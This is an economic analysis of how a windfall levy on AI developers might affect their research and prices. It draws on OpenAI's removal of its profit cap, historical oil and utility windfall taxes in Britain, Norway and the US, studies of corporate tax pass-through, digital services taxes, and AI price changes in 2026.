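OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. Investors, employees and the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, now hold ordinary shares without a cap. The foundation received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion and the old caps would have limited everyone else's claims to $1 trillion, the non-profit would have received $4 trillion under the caps. A 26% stake would give it $1.3 trillion, before counting the extra shares or any dilution.

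Investors wanted to change more than the cap. In November 2023, the non-profit's board had dismissed Sam Altman with almost no warning, then reinstated him within days. Investors had put billions into the company and had good reason to want more control over it. They also wanted shares they could eventually sell on a stock exchange, which would be harder with claims that expired at different multiples of the amount invested.

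In May 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to free the company from the non-profit's control but went ahead with removing the cap, and SoftBank still paid in full. Ending the non-profit's control was therefore not essential, at least for SoftBank. The cap and the desire for ordinary, tradable shares both remain possible motives, and this case can't separate them because the plan addressed both at once.

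OpenAI's own explanation, in *Evolving OpenAI's Structure*, was that the cap made sense when one company might dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This is slightly odd as an explanation of what investors wanted, because competition makes enormous returns less likely, and investors who expected competition should have cared less about a limit on them. Their insistence on removing the cap suggests either that they still hoped for a windfall or that they mainly wanted ordinary shares. OpenAI also had to compete for money with Anthropic and xAI, which didn't cap their investors' returns.

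OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, about twice what investors had committed in all its years under the cap. But its revenue had grown, and Anthropic raised comparable sums in the same market. OpenAI's research programme grew fast for several years under a high cap, though investors later made removing the cap a condition of investing large sums. This doesn't show how much less research OpenAI would have done if it had kept the cap.

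### From patents and drugs to an AI windfall

A windfall levy differs from these examples because it applies only to profit above a threshold. If half of a developer's expected payoff lies above the threshold, a 20% levy reduces the total expected payoff by 10%. Research would then fall by about 2% with the elasticity that Dubois and colleagues found for drugs, by 5% with the elasticity for company inventors, and by 19% in the payoff model.

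The policy Adams simulated is the nearest equivalent, because it left four fifths of drugs untouched. It still reduced the number of new drugs by 8% in the long run, since the most profitable drugs earn most of the industry's money. But drug companies can estimate the value of a great success from dozens of past ones. No company has earned $1 trillion in a year, so AI investors have to guess how likely that is and how much of it a government would let them keep.

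The effect of a tax on research also depends on whether competitors pay it. When a state or town raises its tax, local firms pay more but their competitors elsewhere don't, so the estimates from American states and German towns resemble a pledge that only some developers sign. Drug price cuts affect every company selling in the same market, much like a levy on all developers. Two developers competing for a single prize also respond less to a levy than a lone developer does. In the simple contest, a 20% levy on both reduced research by 20%. That is still a larger drop than the drug evidence suggests, although several competing drugs can sell in the same market, while an AI race might have only one winner.

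AI developers would probably respond faster than drug companies. They train new models every few months, so a decline in research that takes two decades to build up in medicine might take a few years in AI. Long-term contracts for computing power would delay the decline somewhat.

Developers who care about more than money should respond less to a levy. Suppose half of the lone developer's $100 billion prize is profit, and the other half is the value it places on building the technology or on preventing a rival from building it. A 20% levy on the profit then reduces the whole prize by 10%, and research falls by 19% instead of 36%. But even people with a strong interest in their work respond to money. Akcigit and colleagues found that when personal income taxes rose, independent inventors, who might seem most likely to work for the love of it, reduced their patenting more than company inventors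 did.

Founders with a mission also need outside money, so even a founder who would gladly work for a tenth of the payoff has to offer investors returns competitive with other developers'. OpenAI's leaders had promised that most of an extreme windfall would go to humanity, and they kept that promise for as long as investors would fund the company on those terms.

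## What earlier windfall taxes did to investment

Governments have taxed windfalls many times, at first mostly during wars and later mostly on oil producers. These taxes fell on factories and oil wells rather than research, but they show how companies respond when a government takes a large share of an unexpected profit. The tax rate alone explains little about how much companies invest. Britain and Norway both take 78% of North Sea oil profits, and companies drill dozens of exploration wells in Norwegian waters every year. In British waters they drilled none in 2025, for the first time since the 1960s, according to RSM UK's *Energy Price Levy continue to fall as downward trend set to break*. Geology explains part of the difference, and the design of the two taxes may explain some of the rest.

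The wartime and Norwegian rates in the table come from *Excess Profit Taxes* (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022), an International Monetary Fund working paper. The American figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s*. The figures for Britain's Energy Profits Levy come from *Oil and gas revenues*, a guide by the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official budget forecaster, and from HM Treasury's *Offshore Industry* (2025).

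| Tax | Rate and base | When | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| British excess profits duty | 80% (in 1918) of profit above a pre-war standard | First World War and after | 32% of government revenue in 1918 |
| American crude oil tax | 22.5% to 70% of the price above a base price | 1980 to 1988 | $80 billion |
| British utilities levy | 23% of a company's gain in value since privatisation | Once, in 1997 | £5.2 billion |
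| British Energy Profits Levy | 25%, later 35% and then 38%, of oil and gas profit | 2022 to 2030 | More than £11 billion by December 2025 |
| Norwegian special petroleum tax | 56% of oil and gas profit, on top of ordinary company tax | Since 1975 | Several hundred billion kroner a year since 2022 |

### Taxing the price instead of the profit

Congress passed the crude oil tax in April 1980 as part of a deal to end price controls. Though officially called the windfall profit tax, it did not account for most of a producer's costs. A major oil company with an old field paid 70% of the price above $12.81 a barrel. At the 1980 average world price of $32.37, the tax was $13.69 a barrel, whether the barrel cost $5 or $15 to produce. The company kept $13.68 on a $5 barrel and $3.68 on a $15 barrel. A 50% tax on profit would have taken the same $13.69 from the $5 barrel but only $8.69 from the $15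 barrel.

Rao (2018), in *Taxes and US Oil Production*, measured the tax's effect on wells in California. The tax rate depended on a well's age, its output and the type of oil, so Rao could compare wells taxed at different rates in the same month, when world prices and expectations were the same. A 10% fall in the after-tax price reduced output by 3% to 4%. In an earlier draft, Rao found that nearly all of this reduction came from pumped wells producing less, while few wells closed and wells that flowed under natural pressure didn't respond.

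The Congressional Research Service had no such estimate when it studied the tax in 2006, so it assumed three possible responses. Under these assumptions, the tax reduced American oil output between 1980 and 1986 by 1.2%, 3% or 4.8%. (The study's summary gives a maximum of 8%, which doesn't match its table.) Rao's results imply a loss of about 2% if wells elsewhere responded as California's did. That may be too high, because California's heavy oil is expensive to extract. The tax was also temporary, so some producers probably left oil in the ground to sell after it expired.

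A loss of 2% is small for a tax with a top rate of 70%. But Rao measured output from existing wells and left out the decision to drill new ones, which is closer to the decision to start an AI research project. Congress taxed newly discovered oil at a lower rate, 30% at first and later 22.5%, to protect investment in new wells.

The tax also raised only a fifth of the $393 billion that Congress expected, mainly because oil prices fell instead of rising. By 1987 it raised almost nothing, and Congress repealed it the next year. Lawmakers have since proposed taxes with the same design. According to Georgia Tech, one bill in Congress in 2026 would take 50% of the oil price above $69, and another would take everything above $75. At July's average price of $84, a producer would owe $7.50 or $9 a barrel even if it made no profit. A tax on AI revenue or tokens has the same weakness, and it would be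 hardest on developers whose computing costs are high compared with their sales.

### A single charge on past gains

In 1997 Britain's new Labour government taxed the utilities that earlier governments had privatised, including the water and electricity companies. It valued each company at nine times its average yearly profit in the first four years after the sale, subtracted the sale price, and took 23% of the difference. If investors had bought a company for £500 million and it then earned £100 million a year, the formula valued it at £900 million and the company owed £92 million.

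The levy was equivalent to a tax of about 52% on four years of profit above a return of 11% a year on the sale price. The US Supreme Court did almost the same calculation in 2013, in *PPL Corp. v. Commissioner*, when it ruled that the levy was in substance a tax on excess profits.

The tax fell on profits the companies had already earned, so nothing they did afterwards could change the bill. They might still have invested less because they had less cash or feared a second tax, but there seems to be no good estimate of either effect. Any response is hard to detect because regulators set these companies' prices and reviewed their investment plans.

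An AI version would need past profits to tax. OpenAI and Anthropic have had few, so most of the charge would fall on companies such as Alphabet and Nvidia. The government never sold these companies, so it would also have no sale price to use as a benchmark. It could tax the rise in their share prices instead, but share prices include profits that investors expect in the future, so the companies might be taxed on profits they never make.

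### Deductions and losses

Britain's Energy Profits Levy started in May 2022 as a 25% tax on profit, on top of the 40% that oil and gas producers already paid. Producers could immediately deduct the full cost of new investment, plus a further 80%. If a producer with enough taxable profit invested £100, it saved £45 of the levy and £46.25 of its other taxes, so its owners bore £8.75 of the cost. They kept £35 of every £100 the project earned, so a £100 project could earn £25 and still break even for them. Hebous and colleagues call it gold-plating when tax relief is so generous that it makes unviable projects worthwhile.

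By November 2024 the rate had risen to 38% and the government had removed most of the extra deduction. The owners then bore £15.75 of each £100 invested and kept £22 of each £100 earned, so a project still needed to earn only about £72 for each £100 invested to break even, before interest.

Those sums leave out the cost of dismantling a platform, which producers can't deduct from the levy, according to Deloitte's *Upstream oil and gas taxation*. Suppose a project costs £100, earns £150 and then costs £30 to dismantle, for a profit of £20 before tax. After tax relief, the owners pay £15.75 of the initial cost and £18 of the dismantling cost. If the levy still applies when the oil flows, they keep £33 of the earnings and lose £0.75 overall. If the levy has expired by then, they keep £90 of the earnings and make about £56. Whether the project looks worth building therefore depends on whether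 the company believes the levy will end on time.

A newcomer with no profits to deduct its spending from has to pay the full £100 and wait for tax relief, so the company may be worth more to a profitable rival than on its own. The OBR reports that producers with large accumulated losses have been merging with tax-paying companies, which uses up the losses and reduces government revenue for several years. A windfall tax on AI that didn't refund losses would similarly encourage large technology companies to buy specialist developers.

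Norway deals with this by covering most of the cost of investment through the tax system. Since a reform in 2022, its special petroleum tax has worked much like a cash-flow tax. A profitable company that invests 100 kroner saves about 72 kroner in tax at once, and 78 in total over the next few years. Its owners therefore bear 22% of the cost and keep 22% of the earnings. A newcomer that spends 100 million kroner on a dry well gets about 72 million back from the government.

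Norway refunded exploration losses even before the reform. Hebous and colleagues found at least 32 countries with a tax on excess profits from oil, gas or minerals, but only Norway paid such refunds. In the others, companies carry their losses forward, usually with interest. This is as good as a refund only if a company eventually makes enough profit to use its losses, and most AI start-ups won't.

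### How much of Britain's decline the levy explains

Forecasters expect North Sea investment to drop by 40% by the end of 2026, according to RSM UK, and the industry blames the levy for much of the fall. In its *Business Outlook Report 2026* (2026), the industry's lobby group, OEUK, expects about £17 billion of investment in oil and gas over ten years, compared with £86 billion in offshore wind. According to AGCC's *Windfall tax reform would yield extra £15.7 billion in taxes*, OEUK says that reforming the levy in 2026 would allow £50 billion of projects to go ahead and raise tax receipts over a decade from £32.9 billion to £48.6 billion. But £7.5 billion of the expected receipts is payroll tax, and many of the workers would otherwise have paid tax in other jobs.

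The other explanation is that the oil is running out. *Sovereign Hold-Up and Technology Adoption* (Fioretti, Iaria and colleagues, 2026) reports that the North Sea produced about 8% of the world's oil and gas at its peak and 4% in 2020, two years before the levy. Even World Oil's *Windfall tax stays* (2025), which reports the industry's complaints, notes that many of the producers cutting back already had declining fields. The government has also ruled out new exploration licences, which would reduce drilling at any tax rate.

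Revenue has fallen far short of forecasts, but most of the shortfall isn't evidence of lost investment. Figures compiled by the Scottish Government (2026) show that in November 2022 the OBR expected the levy to raise £41.6 billion over the six years to March 2028. Four months later, it expected £25.9 billion, mainly because gas prices had fallen. Cancelled projects can't explain such a fast drop, because new projects take years to build and start paying tax. By November 2025, the forecast for the same six years had dropped to £15.7 billion, although the rate had gone up. Pinsent Masons reports that the OBR attributes the further decline in North Sea revenue it expects by 2030-31 to falling production.

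Oil prices recovered in 2026 because of the Iran war, but revenue from the levy didn't return to its earlier level. The levy raised £762 million in July 2026, compared with £928 million in July 2025, according to RSM UK's *Energy profit levy revenues show year-on-year decrease despite oil price hikes* (2026). RSM UK blames both licence restrictions and high taxes, and doesn't try to separate their effects.

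Some projects are held up by a lack of government approval rather than by the levy. Lyon (2026) reports in *Healey's Budget prices in wave of fresh North Sea drilling* that the October 2026 Budget assumes the government will approve more than a billion barrels from new discoveries. That is equal to almost a third of the 3.25 billion barrels that OEUK counts in viable developments. Companies could still decide not to invest after getting approval, and if many of these projects stall at that point, the case against the levy will be stronger.

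No estimate separates the levy's effect on investment from the effects of geology, prices and licensing. The levy probably reduced investment, but its effect on profitable producers' calculations can't fully explain the reduction, because the deductions made most new projects cheaper for them. The reduction more likely came from companies that had no profits to deduct from, and from companies that didn't know what the tax would be when their oil reached the market.

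### Taxes that come back

Producers had good reason to doubt the levy's end date. It was supposed to expire by December 2025, but in less than two and a half years ministers extended it to March 2028, March 2029 and then March 2030, and raised the rate twice. Full Fact's *The Conservatives* (2026) points out that a Conservative government made the first extension and announced the second, before Labour added the third. The change of government therefore did not protect investors from a further extension.

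Other temporary taxes have lasted or returned in the same way. Britain introduced an excess profits tax in the First World War and another shortly before the Second. The United States had one in each of those wars and a third from 1950, during the Korean War. Legal 500's *Energy Regulatory Update (UK)* (2026) reports that Britain will keep its current levy on electricity generators for years beyond its planned end in 2028, though new investment remains exempt. In January Britain will also double its surcharge on bank profits to 6% for 15 months, according to Daily Sabah's *UK budget lifts tax on bank profits to extend energy support* (2026), though banks may doubt that the increase will end on time.

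The best evidence that such doubts reduce investment comes from a 1985 ruling by Norway's Supreme Court that the government couldn't change the terms of existing oil licences retroactively. Britain's Parliament kept that power and used it. Fioretti and colleagues compared companies that had similar fields but different proportions of those fields in Norway. They looked at enhanced oil recovery, which gets more oil out of a field but requires expensive wells and equipment with little use elsewhere.

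Companies whose share of suitable Norwegian fields was ten percentage points larger became 3.5 percentage points more likely to adopt the method, which nearly doubled their adoption rate. Their production rose by 38%. Oil prices collapsed a year after the ruling and may have affected the two countries differently, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Still, the response was large for a ruling that cut no tax. Norway has changed its special tax rate several times since, which suggests that investors can tolerate some changes if the government can't rewrite their existing contracts.

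Most governments would find such a promise hard to make. Fioretti and colleagues found that only 31% of national constitutions prohibit retroactive laws outside criminal law. The US Constitution's ban on retroactive laws covers only criminal ones, so it wouldn't stop Congress from raising a windfall tax after a developer had built its data centres.

A government can also publish the rule for the next windfall in advance. Britain plans to replace the Energy Profits Levy in April 2030 with a permanent charge that applies only when prices are high, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Budget 2026* (2026). For 2026-27, Deloitte gives the thresholds as $90 a barrel for oil and 90 pence a therm for gas, rising with inflation. Producers can plan around these thresholds, as an AI developer could around the Windfall Clause's published rates. This helps only if ministers keep to the thresholds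 during the next price spike.

### How an AI company differs from an oil field

Hebous and colleagues use the term location-specific rent for the extra profit from something like an oil field, which existed before the company arrived and can't be moved. They distinguish it from firm-specific rent, which comes from something a company has built or controls, such as a patent or a dominant market position. AI developers have some assets of each kind.

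| Asset | Can its owner move it abroad? | How long does it stay valuable? |
|---|---|---|
| Site with a large power connection | No | Decades |
| Data-centre building | No | Decades |
| AI chips | Yes, but slowly and subject to export controls | A few years |
| Trained model | Yes, within hours | Often months |
| Secret research methods | Yes | Until rivals discover them |
| Access to local customers | No | While customers prefer the product |

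A site with a power connection is most like an oil field. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Britain will cap new data-centre connections by region after 2030, which should make existing ones scarcer and more valuable. A government could tax that extra value heavily without losing the site. But this would take little from AI developers that rent their computers, since the profit from a scarce site goes to its owner. A tax on all of a data centre's earnings would resemble an oil-field tax much less, because it would also fall on the chips, which companies have to keep buying.

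A developer can't move its customers to another country either. Hebous and colleagues suggest calculating a multinational's excess profit worldwide and dividing it among countries according to its sales in each. A developer that moved its headquarters and models to Dubai would still owe tax in America on the share of excess profit allocated to its sales there. This would reduce the incentive to leave, but a developer deciding how much research to do would still expect to keep less of the profit from winning.

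Of an AI developer's assets, its lead over rivals is the least like an oil field, because it can disappear much faster. Rao's draft reports that of the California wells producing in 1977, 69% were still producing ten years later and 34% in 2007. By contrast, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world to ninth in about two months. An oil company can cut investment and keep selling oil from its old wells for years, but a developer that stops research will soon have little left to sell. A developer also can't delay research until a temporary tax expires, as some oil producers delayed production in the 1980s, because a rival would probably make the same discovery first.

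Excess profit is harder to measure in AI too. Wartime governments usually treated profit as excessive if it exceeded a company's pre-war average or a fixed return on its capital, often 8%. A young developer has no profitable past, and most of its capital is research that doesn't appear on its balance sheet. Suppose it has spent $50 billion on research and $10 billion on equipment, and now earns $6 billion a year. An 8% allowance on the equipment alone would be $0.8 billion, so the tax would treat $5.2 billion as excess. Including the research would raise the allowance to $4.8 billion and reduce the excess to $1.2 billion.

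Exploration is a better model for AI research than production, because an explorer pays for many dry wells before it finds oil and has nothing to tax until it does. But the most careful American study left exploration out, and in Britain the licence ban makes the effect of the tax hard to isolate. Norway's refunds suggest that a country can combine a 78% tax with plenty of exploration, although oil will still be valuable in twenty years, while the results of AI research may lose their value sooner.

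Governments may also hesitate to tax AI developers too heavily because a lead in AI is short-lived. A government that overtaxes old oil wells can collect money for years before production drops noticeably. If it overtaxed AI developers, they could fall behind foreign rivals within a year or two, and the government would lose much of the revenue.

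## Do customers end up paying?

A developer that owes a levy might try to recover the money by raising prices. If it succeeded, it would have that money for research again, and the public would be funding its own windfall payments through higher prices. Pass-through, the share of a tax that reaches customers as higher prices, depends mostly on whether the government taxes profit or sales.

### Taxing profit and taxing sales

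Suppose an AI service costs its developer $20 per customer to run, and the number of customers is 100 minus the price in dollars. At $60, the developer has 40 customers and earns $40 on each, a profit of $1,600. At $59 or $61 it would earn $1,599, so $60 is the most profitable price. A 50% profit tax leaves the developer with $800 at $60 and $799.50 at $59 or $61, so $60 is still the most profitable price. If a higher price were more profitable, the developer would have charged it before the tax.

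A 10% revenue tax is different because it also takes a tenth of the money that covers costs. The developer now needs $22.22 of revenue to pay for $20 of computing, so it sets its price as if each customer cost $22.22. With this demand, the most profitable price is halfway between the cost and $100, the price at which nobody buys, so the price rises to about $61.11. A token tax of a fixed $6 per customer would raise the cost to $26 and the price to $63.

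| Tax | Best price | Customers | Developer keeps | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | nothing |
| 50% of profit | $60 | 40 | $800 | $800 |
| 10% of revenue | $61.11 | 38.9 | $1,361 | $238 |
| $6 per customer | $63 | 37 | $1,369 | $222 |

Customers pay 18% of the revenue tax on each sale and half of the fixed tax. These shares depend on the shape of demand. If the developer always lost the same percentage of its customers when it raised its price by 1%, it would charge a fixed multiple of its costs. The revenue tax would then raise the price by 11%, and customers would pay all of it. The profit tax would still not change the price.

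A windfall levy that refunds nothing for failed research can discourage research, but it would not change the price customers pay. By the time a model is on sale, the developer has already paid for the research and wants the price that earns the most, which is the same with or without the levy.

### When a profit tax does raise prices

A profit tax acts partly like a revenue tax if the developer can't deduct all its costs. If only $10 of the $20 cost per customer is deductible, a 50% tax makes the developer act as if each customer cost $30, and the price rises to $65. In the model in *Market Power and the Heterogeneous Pass-through of Corporate Taxes to Consumer Prices* (Dedola, Osbat and Reinelt, 2025), one more percentage point of tax raises a manufacturer's price by roughly 1% times the share of its costs that it can't deduct, so there is no effect if it can deduct everything. Senator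 Wyden's draft would remove tax breaks for data centres, which would move AI further from full deductibility.

Prices can also rise later if a levy discourages investment. If the developer builds enough data centres to serve 36 customers instead of 40, it can charge $64.

A levy may also drive out a competitor. Suppose three identical developers share this market, each choosing how many customers to serve given what the others do. The price is $40, and each earns $400 before paying $300 for research. A 50% tax on the $400, with no deduction for research, takes $200 from each developer, so all three lose money. One leaves, the other two return to profit, and the price rises to about $46.67. If the research cost were deductible, all three would stay.

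Finally, a developer may be holding its price down to win customers it hopes to keep for years. At $40, the single developer in the first example earns $1,200 instead of $1,600. A 50% tax leaves it with $600, so if it owes lenders $700, it has to raise its price to about $46. A developer with plenty of cash could stay at $40. A temporary levy might even lead it to cut its price further, because the government would bear half the profit lost now and take none of the profit gained after the levy expired.

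### What happened to prices after real taxes

Several studies have found that ordinary corporate taxes raise prices. In *Corporate Taxes and Retail Prices*, Baker, Sun and Yannelis (2023) compared products sold by the same retailer in the same American state and year, but made by manufacturers that faced different state taxes. They left out products sold in the state where they were made, since the local economy could affect both the tax and the price. A one percentage point increase in a manufacturer's tax rate raised its prices by 0.24%. Prices did not rise in this way at firms whose owners pay personal income tax instead of corporate tax, which suggests that the corporate tax caused the increase.

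Baker and colleagues estimate that consumers bear 40% to 50% of the total loss to consumers, workers and owners. Their estimate was 41% in the 2019 draft of *Corporate Taxes and Retail Prices* and 31% in the 2020 draft. In both drafts, the estimated effects were larger for cheaper products and those that poorer households buy, but in the 2023 version they were smaller for these products.

Dedola and colleagues studied 1,058 changes in German local business taxes between 2013 and 2017, which affected 4,754 producers of food and household goods. A one-percentage-point increase raised prices elsewhere in Germany by 0.3% within a year, and more for products with a large market share. This estimate and the American one both seem large for the size of the tax. If a manufacturer's taxable profit is 10% of its sales, another percentage point of tax costs it 0.1% of sales, less than half of what the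 price increase costs its customers. Either the tax raised the manufacturer's costs in other ways or the estimates are too high.

Petrol stations are a simpler case. In *Do consumers pay the corporate tax?*, Jacob, Mueller and Wulff (2023) estimate that drivers bore about 64% of German local business taxes, and more where they had less choice about buying fuel. The taxes also reduced the number and size of the firms, so part of the price increase may have come from weaker competition. In an earlier summary covering more than 15,000 stations, Jacob, Müller and Wulff (2020) estimate that prices rose by 0.1 euro cents for each percentage point of tax. Stations near a border with a country where fuel was cheaper didn't raise their prices.

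Sellers pass on more of a tax when it applies to each unit sold. Stolper (2024), in *Income and Energy Tax Pass-through*, found that Spanish fuel stations passed on about 91% of regional diesel tax increases between 2010 and 2013.

Winter, Doerrenberg and colleagues (2025) asked German firms how they would respond to hypothetical changes in profit tax. Firms tended to say they would respond to an increase by raising prices and reducing payments to owners, but that they would be more likely to use a cut for workers and investment. If firms do what they said, repealing a levy might not bring prices back down.

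None of these corporate taxes falls on rent alone. German firms, for example, can't deduct the normal return, which is the return that shareholders require, so the local tax takes part of it. A tax that exempted the normal return should raise prices much less, though it could still raise them by driving out a rival or depleting a developer's cash.

### The fees after digital services taxes

The closest precedent for a tax on AI revenue is the digital services tax, which several countries charge on the sales of large internet companies. Britain introduced a 2% tax in 2020. Oakes reports in *Google to pass on cost of 2% digital tax to UK advertisers* that Google told advertisers it would add 2% to the cost of ads served in Britain and 5% in Austria and Turkey. The Tax Foundation reported that Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%, a year after a similar increase in France. The fee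 on a £100 toy rose from 15% to 15.3%, or by 30p, which almost exactly covers a 2% tax on the new fee. Amazon later replaced these increases with a separate charge, according to its *Change to digital services tax charges from October 1*.

Apple split the cost of digital services taxes with app developers by deducting 2% from British app sales, and 3% from French and Italian ones, before dividing the rest, SiliconANGLE (2020) reported. At a 30% commission, a £100 British sale then brought the developer £68.60 instead of £70 and Apple £29.40 instead of £30. In Turkey, Apple raised App Store prices by 7.5%, according to PYMNTS. But eBay declined to charge its sellers more, according to IT Pro's *How tech firms are responding to the UK's Digital Services Tax*.

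Customers may not have borne the tax, even where it appeared as a new line on their bills. Advertisers bid for space on Google, so an advertiser that lowered its bids by 2% would spend about the same as before, and Google would bear the cost. The announcements show what the companies tried to charge, but nobody seems to have measured what advertisers ended up paying.

Several European countries that taxed energy companies' windfall profits also banned the companies from passing the tax on to customers, according to Transport & Environment's *Taxing fossil fuel profits, not consumers*. The campaign group concedes that such a ban is hard to enforce, because companies raise prices for many reasons, and it wants the EU to agree on a way to detect pass-through. Detection would be even harder in AI, where prices change every few weeks.

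### AI prices in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, by 80% and of the mid-range Terra by 20%, according to CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend*. In August, it cut the price of its flagship, Sol, by more than 20%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026). The Stack reported that Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. In September, Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20%.

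OpenAI said it was passing on efficiency gains that had lowered the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%, according to ITWeb's *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*. That saving could explain Terra's price cut but not Luna's. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* suggests that pressure from cheaper rivals, especially Chinese ones, also contributed. If rivals limit what a developer can charge, it can't easily pass on a tax that they don't owe. A tax on every developer's sales would raise costs for all of them, so customers would pay more of it.

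Customers might barely notice a price increase. Morningstar, an investment research firm, calculates that the price of processing text at a given level of performance has dropped 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That is about 15% a month, a rate that would offset even an 11% increase in about three weeks, though customers would still pay more than they would have without the tax. Many companies' total bills are rising anyway because they use more tokens per task. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Sam Altman called worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far." Developers would find it harder to raise prices for customers who already resent their bills.

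Margins matter mainly for taxes on revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve customers. If serving costs are the other 15% of the price, a 10% revenue tax has the same effect on pricing as a cost increase of about 1.7% of the price. With straight-line demand, Anthropic would pass on half of that and raise its price by less than 1%. The true increase is probably somewhat higher, because the extra computing Anthropic buys at short notice costs more than the average for its computing.

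But that 85% margin also has to cover research, sales and other expenses. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was only 11%, according to Mowshowitz, so a 5% revenue tax would take almost half of it. Anthropic could absorb such a tax for a while, but a permanent one would give it a reason to do less research and might drive developers with less cash out of the market.

Cheap open-weight models limit how far a closed developer can raise its prices. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Vercel's platform lets software developers switch between models. Open models processed more than half of all text there in August, up from 13% in April, TechCentral.ie reports. Anthropic still collected nearly two thirds of the spending on the platform, so many customers will pay extra for a better model.

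A tax on everyone's tokens would probably raise open-weight prices the most. Any company with enough computers can sell access to a model that anyone can download, so competition should leave sellers little profit to absorb a tax. A fixed tax would also fall hardest on the cheapest models. Ten cents per million tokens would be half of Luna's price for reading text but 5% of Terra's. If buyers paid the tax in full, some would switch to more expensive models because the relative price difference would be smaller.

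The shortage of computing power makes developers less likely to pass the tax on to customers in the short run. Suppose the developer in the first example has enough computers for only 30 customers. It can keep them all in use at $70. It would still charge $70 under a 10% revenue tax, because a higher price would leave computers idle, so the developer would bear the whole tax.

Anthropic, however, says that customers want more than it can supply. Like a developer that charges $60 and turns ten customers away, it could therefore raise its price without losing any sales, with or without the tax. It presumably holds back to keep customers loyal. A levy that left it short of cash could lead it to raise prices, but its large reserves make that unlikely for now.

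### If only the leader raises its price

When a tax applies to only one developer, that developer loses some customers to rivals if it raises its price. Suppose two developers sell similar services that cost $20 per customer to provide. Each would have 100 customers if both services were free. A developer loses two customers for every dollar it charges and gains one for every dollar its rival charges. Before the tax, both charge $46.67 and have about 53 customers. Then the leader alone has to pay a 10% tax on its revenue.

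| | Price | Customers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer, no tax | $46.67 | 53.3 | $1,422 |
| Leader, taxed | $47.85 | 51.3 | $1,182 |
| Rival, untaxed | $46.96 | 53.9 | $1,454 |

The leader raises its price by 2.5% and loses 4% of its customers. If both developers owed the tax, each would raise its price by 3.2%, so an untaxed rival reduces pass-through but doesn't eliminate it. The rival also charges slightly more, and its profit rises by 2%, which it can spend on catching up. With a profit tax on the leader, both prices would stay at $46.67 and no customers would move to the rival.

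Real customers might leave faster. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, and its five largest customers bring in about a quarter of the total, so losing one would hurt revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The shift to open models on Vercel within four months also suggests customers can switch quickly.

Rivals also need spare computing power to take the leader's customers. If they are short of chips too, they can serve few new customers and may raise their own prices. The leader would then keep most of its customers, and both its customers and its rivals' customers would pay more.
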